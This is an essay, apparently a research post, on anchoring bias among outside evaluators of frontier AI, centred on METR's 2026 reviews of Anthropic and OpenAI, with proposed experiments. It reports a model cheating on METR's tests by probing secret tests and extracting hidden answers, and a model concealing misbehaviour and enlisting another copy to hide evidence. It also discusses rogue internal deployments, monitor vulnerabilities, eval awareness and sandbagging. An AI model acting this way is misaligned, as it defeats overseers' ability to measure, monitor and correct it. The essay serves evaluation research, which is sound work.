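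METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that the model was not capable enough, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research. METR accepted the conclusion but told readers that Anthropic's argument for it was inadequate. A reviewer strongly anchored by Anthropic's report would have been less likely to criticize the argument.

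Anchoring could still have affected how much weight METR gave the outside evidence. The absence of reports is reassuring only if someone would have noticed and reported the ability. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% chance that the model can automate important research, and expects a 70% chance of credible reports by now if it can. Hearing none would lower the reviewer's estimate to about 3%. If the chance of reports were only 20%, perhaps because companies would keep such a success secret, the estimate would fall only to about 8%. METR did not publish such estimates, so readers cannot tell whether it gave the absence of reports too much weight.

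Evidence from public use also comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, and there is none for models the company never releases.

METR published two versions of this review, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The second version drops the issue about the missing answer and a minor complaint that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" in describing the improvements to the model's tools. Unlike with the 2025 totals, readers can see which objections were dropped and why. METR recommends reading the original version.

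### When the evaluator's own test fails

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by running its own tests instead of reviewing a risk report. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it hid code in its early submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

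The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tests can measure reliably |

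METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores OpenAI had provided.

METR had good reason to give OpenAI's scores a lot of weight because its own result was so uncertain. The middle estimate in the table has an interval that spans a factor of almost 900. Suppose OpenAI's scores implied a time horizon with a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value. If neither source was biased and their errors were unrelated, the best weighted average (taken on a logarithmic scale, because the errors are multiples) would give OpenAI's evidence a weight of about 0.96.

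Giving OpenAI's scores this much weight can be rational, but it leaves the developer's claim almost untested, because any bias in the scores would carry over almost fully into METR's conclusion. The trend in capabilities provides a partial check, but it is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it. An anchored evaluator and an unbiased one would both have ended up close to OpenAI's evidence in this case, so readers could not tell them apart by their conclusions.

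OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, in which the model had concealed misbehavior and tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because a company that notices them would probably notice more dangerous behavior too. Consistent with this reasoning, METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

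However, OpenAI could share only the incidents it had caught. If it caught 20, METR could not tell whether the model had caused 21 or 200. Attacking the monitoring system directly gives better evidence of what it misses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its report on one such exercise, in which METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents on and before 21 July. OpenAI replied that it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use. METR had not verified this, so outside evaluators still had to accept OpenAI's claim or check it themselves.

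### What METR left out of its industry report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered February and March 2026. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such a deployment hard to shut down.

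That is an uncomfortable finding for all four companies, and it counts against any idea that METR simply adopts developers' conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the public report. But METR also listed several concessions it had made to them:

- A company could leave the exercise without any public mention at any point before it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their own information. METR noted this explicitly only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
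- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not particularly relevant to the main assessment.

The companies' right to leave silently removes a useful signal. In Grossman and Milgrom's theory, readers can treat silence as bad news only if they know that someone chose it. A report that names four participants would look the same whether METR had started with four companies or six.

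Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is good editing, but it introduces bias if METR held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. METR does not say whether it also removed flattering claims of the same quality. It does say that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions.

METR's staff had formed the unflattering judgments before deciding not to publish them, so anchoring is not the best explanation for these omissions. The decision belongs to the second step in Nelson's model of skepticism. A blind estimate would not have helped, because nothing had distorted METR's view of the evidence. Readers would have learned more from a count of the claims that METR dropped after discussion with a company, even without the claims themselves.

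### An estimate close to the company's own

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most interesting case for anchoring, because the evaluator and the developer each produced a number. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

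Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. The public part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, and the result varied with the method of analysis:

| Analysis of the index | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with earlier |
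|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic published its own view before METR finished. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's August report described a large speed-up in research from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from that version to calculate the pace of progress implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97 times the earlier rate.

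These numbers measure somewhat different things, since a company can speed up its research without improving its models at the same rate, for instance if experiments must wait for computing time. Even so, METR read a figure just under two and then settled on about two, which is what anchoring would produce. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the plausible analyses, and according to Brinsa, METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who expects an answer near two could easily see the analysis that gives 1.9 as the most natural.

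There is also a good case that METR updated its view reasonably. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so something changed their minds. METR also disagreed with Anthropic's presentation, suggesting that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

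None of this rules out anchoring. People who start from a low expectation and move to the company's figure could be responding to the evidence, to the figure or to both. The disagreement over wording was about whether to round 1.97 up, so it hardly shows that METR's estimate was independent. METR and Anthropic also used many of the same records, and any fault in those records would lead both to the same wrong answer, so their agreement is much weaker support than if METR had collected its own data.

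The redactions prevent readers from investigating this question further. METR states that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and an anchor has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This material might justify METR's preference for a figure near two over 1.4, but the public cannot check it. A dated record of METR's planned analysis, made before anyone on the team read Anthropic's private estimate, would have helped without revealing any secrets.

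In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) told the committee chair that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This agreement adds little support for them, because Anthropic had supplied the evidence and its own similar estimate, and would have agreed whether METR had confirmed that estimate or simply adopted it.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, so the cancellation is not evidence that Anthropic disliked the result. But it leaves the public with only Anthropic's own account of the division.

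METR used the same access to review the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters more than one about wording because developers use thresholds to decide when to take further precautions.

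Two weeks earlier, METR had published a much lighter review of another section of the same risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Comparing the two reviews cannot show whether greater access makes evaluators more likely to disagree with a developer, because the reviews cover different subjects. Evaluators would disagree more on a question where the evidence was already close to a threshold, whatever their level of access.

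### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics argue that METR can't act as a check on developers because it depends on them too much. Gyges made the most detailed case in September 2026, soon after Anthropic named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. Gyges objects to METR's social ties to AI companies, its funding, and its small size. METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's employees evaluate models.

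Gyges points out that METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are the companies' main product and could be worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million, according to Gyges, from a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof, and suggests that an accounting firm should publicly review METR for conflicts of interest.

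METR concedes part of this criticism. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text and could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also reported an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential material, and said it had not changed its conclusions because of the review. It defends such arrangements as a way to work out how outside evaluation should function before anyone formalises it.

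Anthropic could likewise have vetoed METR's reviews in the spring of 2026 and the lighter one in October, but it did not. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. An unused veto can still matter if evaluators soften a draft to avoid one. Published documents cannot show this, because the softening would happen before the company saw the draft. METR had said in the spring that it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only, and its November assessment met that aim.

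Bot Mutiny reports two more disclosures in the November assessment. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers still cannot tell how much to correct for these interests, but the colleague's review gives them some protection that the participants in Cain and colleagues' coin experiment lacked.

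Under Anthropic's own standard of independence, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it could not have done the November assessment without the company's data, office access and permission to publish. Any evaluator that works inside a developer will depend on it in this way unless a law or an outside body guarantees the evaluator's access.

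Greater independence would not solve every problem. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to pass. Even an evaluator with no ties to any company would have to use judgment to interpret such results, and a developer's conclusion can anchor that judgment.

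In four reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed each time with Anthropic that the risk in question was low or very low. This record does little to settle the dispute if all four conclusions were sound, because a rigorous evaluator would usually have agreed with them too. An evaluator who wrongly rejected sound conclusions 10% of the time would accept four in a row with a probability of 66% (0.9⁴), compared with 100% for one who accepted everything. Four agreements would then be only about 1.5 times as likely from a credulous evaluator as from a rigorous one.

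METR's objections are better evidence of its rigor than its final verdicts are. A credulous reviewer would probably not have uncovered the problem with training pressure, objected to the missing survey answer, or suggested that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. These findings show that METR can detect flaws in a developer's evidence when it has enough information, but not how often it misses them. Measuring that would require cases in which the flaws are known in advance.

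## Predictions for AI assessments and how to test them

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Pike and colleagues on people who evaluate frontier models, by showing some of them the developer's result before they make their own estimate. Researchers have run related experiments on AI models that grade other models' work, human testers of a shopping assistant, and computer scientists reviewing a paper. Together with the auditing research, these experiments support specific predictions about people who evaluate AI, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effects.

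### Experiments on AI judges and human reviewers

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a score that the text had supposedly received before. The researchers drew this score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it revealed nothing about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when the prompt included it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell the most, by 0.71 points. These prompts also described the text as a revision, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop.

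In closer tests of two models, adding an earlier score changed the ratings much more than raising or lowering that score did. The anchoring index, which compares only high and low anchors, could miss an effect like this. An experiment on evaluators should therefore include a group that sees no number.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four AI models judge whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving a database. The judges could check the work themselves by reading the agent's transcript, running code and inspecting the result. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. A hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run still overturned about 10%.

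In 67% of these wrong reversals for one Claude model and 75% for the other, the model investigated, wrote out the right conclusion, and then gave the expert's verdict instead. Some of Pike and colleagues' auditors similarly picked out the most relevant evidence but still blamed the wrong cause. Evaluators who use models to read transcripts should keep the developer's verdict out of the prompt until the model has given its own.

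There is less evidence on people. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to provoke harmful answers from a shopping assistant, with and without help from AI tools. The help raised the share of successful attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the testers often accepted a tool's assessment of a failure, or its draft report, with few changes. This shows that they relied on supplied conclusions, but not that they relied on them too much, since those conclusions may have been correct.

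Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, found no significant anchoring among 108 computer science researchers who reviewed an invented paper. One group first saw an animated graph of the results that appeared frozen, hiding most of the improvement the paper reported. After scoring the paper, these reviewers saw the working graph and could revise their scores. Their revised scores did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working graph from the start.

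The frozen graph had lowered the first scores only moderately, so the trial could have missed a small effect. The anchor was also the reviewer's own earlier score rather than a figure from someone with a stake in the result. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that evaluators won't anchor on a developer's figure. It is more relevant to the worry that evaluators will stick to their blind estimates, since these experts gave up a first judgment once they saw it was based on a mistake.

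AI researchers also run auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and other people try to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) recounts a 2025 game in which three of four teams found the hidden objective. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which one team examined five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. In the first round, the team classified one of the five correctly and wrongly suspected all three honest models. After receiving more access, it classified two of the five correctly. Neither game varied whether the teams saw a developer's conclusion first, but both show that researchers can build realistic cases with known answers. The second also shows that skilled evaluators can raise many false alarms.

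### What may not carry over from auditing

Auditors compare a company's figures with accounting rules, so they can often agree on whether inventory is overstated and by how much. AI evaluators have no settled rules for when a risk counts as "very low" or how much testing would support that claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks and found it hard to quantify how much confidence the argument deserved. Without such rules, evaluators may rely more on a developer's conclusion than auditors do on a client's figures, and researchers will find it harder to show that an evaluator is wrong.

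The field is also small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues add that developers who grant access to non-public information usually negotiate a separate contract each time and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The Gujarat experiment compared hundreds of plants under one set of rules, and there are too few AI developers to repeat that design.

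Many AI evaluators probably start out warier of developers than auditors are of clients. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio in a personal capacity. They asked for full editorial control, a ban on rewards that depend on the findings, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits, which suggests that they expect pressure. Their wariness might lead them to discount a developer's figure by the right amount or by too much. But distrusting a source does not necessarily stop people from anchoring on its number, since participants in the wheel-of-fortune experiment anchored on a number they had watched a wheel produce.

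Unlike a company's financial records, models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that measured awareness of being tested rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. An unbiased evaluator could then reach the wrong answer because the model had behaved well for both the evaluator and the developer, and a blind estimate would not reveal the error.

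The effect of seeing a figure first is the finding most likely to carry over, because it depends far more on how people judge a supplied number than on accounting. Findings about fees, client pressure and long relationships depend more on institutions, so they may predict the direction of an effect on AI evaluators but are a weak guide to its size.

### The predictions

| | Prediction | Measure | Result that would refute it |
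|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators who see the developer's result first make estimates closer to it than evaluators who work blind | Average distance between the estimate and the developer's figure | Both groups' estimates are equally far from the figure |
| 2 | This gap is larger for overall judgments of risk than for results that evaluators can count | Anchoring index for each kind of judgment, alongside a group that sees no figure | The effect on counts is as large or larger |
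| 3 | Labelling the source changes the weight evaluators give to evidence less than it should, and raw transcripts expose more errors than summaries do | Change in judgment when only the label changes; share of planted errors found with each kind of evidence | Evaluators adjust fully for the source, or find as many errors from summaries |
| 4 | Blind estimates improve discrimination, while general warnings only raise doubt | d′ for a mixture of sound and unsound claims | Blind estimates leave d′ unchanged, or warnings raise it |
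| 5 | Evaluators chosen by the developer report fewer serious issues | Confirmed serious issues that chosen and randomly assigned evaluators report about the same model | Chosen evaluators report as many or more |
| 6 | Embedded access first raises detection, then familiarity may lower it | Share of planted faults found, by month of access | Access brings no early rise, or long-serving evaluators keep pace with newcomers |
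| 7 | Evaluators rely more on the developer's result when their own test fails | Weight given to the developer's result after a working test and a failed one | The weight does not rise |

A small study that found no significant difference would not refute any of these predictions. To refute one, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size.

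Evidence from AI judges partly supports the prediction about overall judgments. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, the earlier score lowered ratings by 0.05 points for code review, compared with 0.28 for creative writing. But the largest drop, 0.34, was for factual question answering, which should be easier to check than creative writing. Brown and colleagues found fewer wrong reversals on programming tasks that come with tests, though they did not measure how checkable each task was.

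To test whether evaluators adjust enough for the source of a claim, researchers need to know how much adjustment is right. Suppose participants learn that 20% of claims are unsound. They also learn that a developer and an outside laboratory both endorse every sound claim, but the developer endorses 60% of the unsound ones and the laboratory endorses 20%. By Bayes' theorem, a claim has a 13% chance of being unsound if the developer endorses it and a 5% chance if the laboratory does. Changing only the name on the endorsement should therefore change participants' estimates by about 8 percentage points. A change of only 3 points would support the prediction that evaluators adjust too little.

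Asking evaluators whether the source influenced them would be less reliable. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges favored answers labelled as the work of an expert or another human over those labelled as a language model's, but hardly ever mentioned the label in their reasons. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents suggest that people may be no better at noticing such an influence.

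Evidence is mixed on whether raw material helps evaluators. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success in the 2025 auditing game depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. That single failure could have had other causes, and the training data was unusually revealing because the hidden objective came from it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave AI auditors either a codebase or transcripts before they probed other models. The results varied a good deal but showed no consistent benefit, and in a test for cheating the codebase seemed to make the auditors less effective. Raw transcripts may help only evaluators who have the time and skill to use them.

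The best available test of a general warning comes from the same AI judges that the false expert note misled. Brown and colleagues added a line telling one model that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. They measured how often the note overturned verdicts the model had got right, and how often it corrected verdicts the model had got wrong:

| | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
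|---|---|---|
| No warning | 18% | 30% |
| Warning | 5% | 12% |

The warning made the model less likely to follow the note, whether the note was wrong or right. If a correction counts as a hit and a wrong reversal as a false alarm, d′ changes little, from 0.39 without the warning to 0.47 with it. This calculation is rough because the verdicts that the model first got wrong probably involved harder tasks. Still, counting only wrong reversals would have made the warning look like a great success. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a similar warning did not reduce the overall effect of an earlier score, though it somewhat improved accuracy in a separate test on industry data.

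Existing reports can provide very little evidence about whether developers choose lenient evaluators. Of the 15 model evaluation reports METR lists, it marks 12 as partnerships with the developer and three as having no company involvement. Those three all cover Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen. Any difference between the two groups in the number of problems METR found could therefore come from the models, the developers or the access METR had. METR also wrote all 15 reports, so they can't be used to compare evaluators.

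In a fair test, an outside body would randomly assign a second evaluator to a model that a chosen evaluator was already assessing, and both would have the same access and time. A third group would then judge which issues were real and serious, without knowing who had reported them. Without that check, evaluators who raised many false alarms would look more rigorous.

Detection by embedded evaluators is harder to measure because nobody knows how many problems there are to find. With the developer's agreement, a few people could plant harmless faults, such as a transcript of misbehavior labelled as safe, in monitoring records at random times. They would keep a sealed list of these faults so that the company's safety staff did not act on false incidents. The researchers could then compare how many of the faults long-serving evaluators and similarly trained newcomers detected. Following one team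 over time would not separate the effects of familiarity from those of growing knowledge of the company and changes in the models.

Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI will produce two reports, but their value as an early comparison is limited because any difference between them could reflect their subjects. Mowshowitz quotes the pilot's plan to cover training incentives in one and evaluations, internal use and detectability in the other. Four months may also be too short for familiarity to do much harm.

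An evaluator whose own test fails has good reason to rely more on the developer, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the two tests were equally accurate at first and their errors were unrelated. A fault that doubles the variance of the evaluator's errors raises the justified weight for the developer's result from 0.5 to 0.67. An evaluator who gave that result a weight of 0.8 would be relying on the developer too much.

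How far an evaluator should rely on the developer's result also depends on why the evaluator's own test failed. A software crash on the evaluator's side does not make the developer's result less reliable, but if the model recognised the evaluator's test, it may have recognised the developer's test too. Researchers could show some participants a test disrupted by a crash and others a test that the model showed signs of recognising, with the same loss of precision in both. Participants who relied on the developer's result equally in both cases would be ignoring a weakness that the two tests may share.

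### A proposed experiment with planted misstatements

The following proposed design would test how order affects estimates and discrimination. It adapts the experiment by Pike and colleagues but adds correct accounts.

1. Researchers run dangerous-capability tests on several models with downloadable weights, and check every transcript to establish the true result. These become eight cases.
2. For each case, they write two versions of a short system card. One reports the results correctly. The other contains a serious misstatement, such as a count of 12 tasks completed out of 40 when the transcripts show 22.
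3. Both versions come with the same transcripts, settings and scoring code. An evaluator who examines this material carefully can find the error.
4. Each participant reviews all eight cases but sees only one version of each card. Four of the cards are sound and four are misstated.
5. For half of each kind, chosen at random, the participant sees the card from the start. For the other half, the participant first records a blind estimate and then receives the card. Total time is the same.
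6. In every case the participant estimates the number of tasks completed and the overall risk, flags any claims that seem wrong and explains why.
7. Two coders who do not know the order decide whether each report has identified the planted misstatement.

Across participants, each card appears in both versions and both orders, so an unusually easy case cannot favor one condition. The misstatements should vary in kind. One card could give a wrong count, another could describe a short test as thorough, and a third could treat a missing survey answer as a "no", as Anthropic did in the survey that METR reviewed.

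Because the evidence in each case is the same, participants who read all of it should reach the same count whichever card they see. Any difference in counts between those who saw 12 and those who saw 22 is a sign of anchoring. If the transcripts are too long to read in full, participants have good reason to give the card some weight, so the researchers should keep the cases short enough for a careful reader to finish.

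The main outcome is the share of misstatements found, but the prediction also requires a rise in d′. If seeing the card late raised that share from 50% to 75% but also raised false alarms on sound cards from 20% to 43%, d′ would stay at about 0.84.

### How many people it would take

With one misstated case per person, the standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

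Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 50% to 75%:

n = (1.342 + 0.556)² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 58

Two groups of 58 make 116 people, more than three times METR's entire staff. Detecting a smaller improvement would require far more people. Liu and colleagues recruited 108 participants, but they could draw on anyone who had a recent computer science publication and either held or was studying for a doctorate.

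Giving each person several cases reduces the number of people needed, because comparing each person's results with their own removes differences in general ability. If a fifth of the variation in results comes from such differences, the researchers would need about 47 reviews of misstated cards in each order (58 × 0.8). With each person reviewing two in each order, that takes 24 people.

Detecting the rise in false alarms from 20% to 43% would take about 51 reviews of sound cards in each order. This would require 26 people reviewing eight cases each, for a total of 208 reviews. At two hours per review, each person would spend 16 hours. Evaluation organisations might be willing to give that time if several shared the work.

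Assessing one case can change how a participant assesses the next. A participant who catches an error in one card may distrust the next, and someone who has made one blind estimate may start making private estimates in other cases. Random ordering spreads these effects across the conditions but doesn't remove them. *AuditBench* notes that people cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so the researchers should reveal nothing until everyone has finished. The calculation also assumes that blind estimates help everyone about equally. If they help some people greatly and others hardly at all, 26 participants are too few to show how the field as a whole would respond.

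The researchers also have to decide what to tell participants. Telling them that some cards contain errors would act as a general warning and might make everyone more careful than they are at work. Liu and colleagues hid their purpose by blaming the frozen graph on a technical fault. In an AI study, the researchers could truthfully say that they are comparing ways to lay out evidence, and explain the rest afterwards.

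Testing the effect of warnings requires a separate group, because people cannot forget a warning before their next case. Before recruiting scarce human participants, researchers could run every variation on AI judges to help find cases that are too easy or too hard. AI judges can review the same case thousands of times with no memory of earlier runs. The human experiment would still be needed, since Brown and colleagues found that even different AI models fail in different ways. The two Claude models made more wrong reversals when they investigated longer, while the two models with downloadable weights made fewer.

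### A proposed comparison of drafts and final reviews

An experiment with invented cards cannot reproduce months of contact with a developer, so a second proposal is to compare drafts of evaluators' reviews with the final versions. METR's totals for its 2025 review of Anthropic were a first step, but they did not include the reason for each change.

Evaluators would save a dated copy before the developer read anything, another after each round of comments, and the final version. Two coders would identify every issue and its severity in each copy, with the names of companies and the order of the drafts removed where possible. They would then look up the correspondence and give each change one main reason:

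- The developer corrected its report or its practice.
- The developer supplied evidence that answered the objection.
- The evaluator found a mistake in its own work.
- The developer required a redaction.
- The records contain no new evidence or other reason for the change.

The last group, the unexplained changes, is the most informative. If developers had no influence, these changes should favor them about half the time. Suppose the coders find 20 such changes across many reviews and 16 favor the developer. If the changes were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. Several changes that result from one phone call are not independent, so the coders should also run the analysis with each review counted once.

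Even a lopsided result could have an innocent explanation. Reviewers may write deliberately harsh first drafts to prompt a full answer, then soften them regardless of who reads them. Comparing these changes with those made during the evaluator's internal review, before the developer sees the draft, would help detect this. Developers may also settle objections in conversations that leave no record, and an evaluator who expects resistance may leave an issue out of the first draft, so comparing drafts would not reveal it.

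Disclosure rules are another confound. Apollo Research, for example, may have to leave out what it learns from OpenAI's employees, so an issue could disappear from the final report even though the evaluators still thought it was real. The coders would need the evaluators' private conclusions as well as the published text to tell whether the evaluators had changed their minds or weren't allowed to publish the issue.

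Coding would be easier if assessments had a common structure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. Coders could then record a verdict on each claim at every stage instead of deciding what counts as one issue. If organisations agreed to start saving their drafts now, the study could be possible within a few years, even if the drafts had to stay confidential until then.
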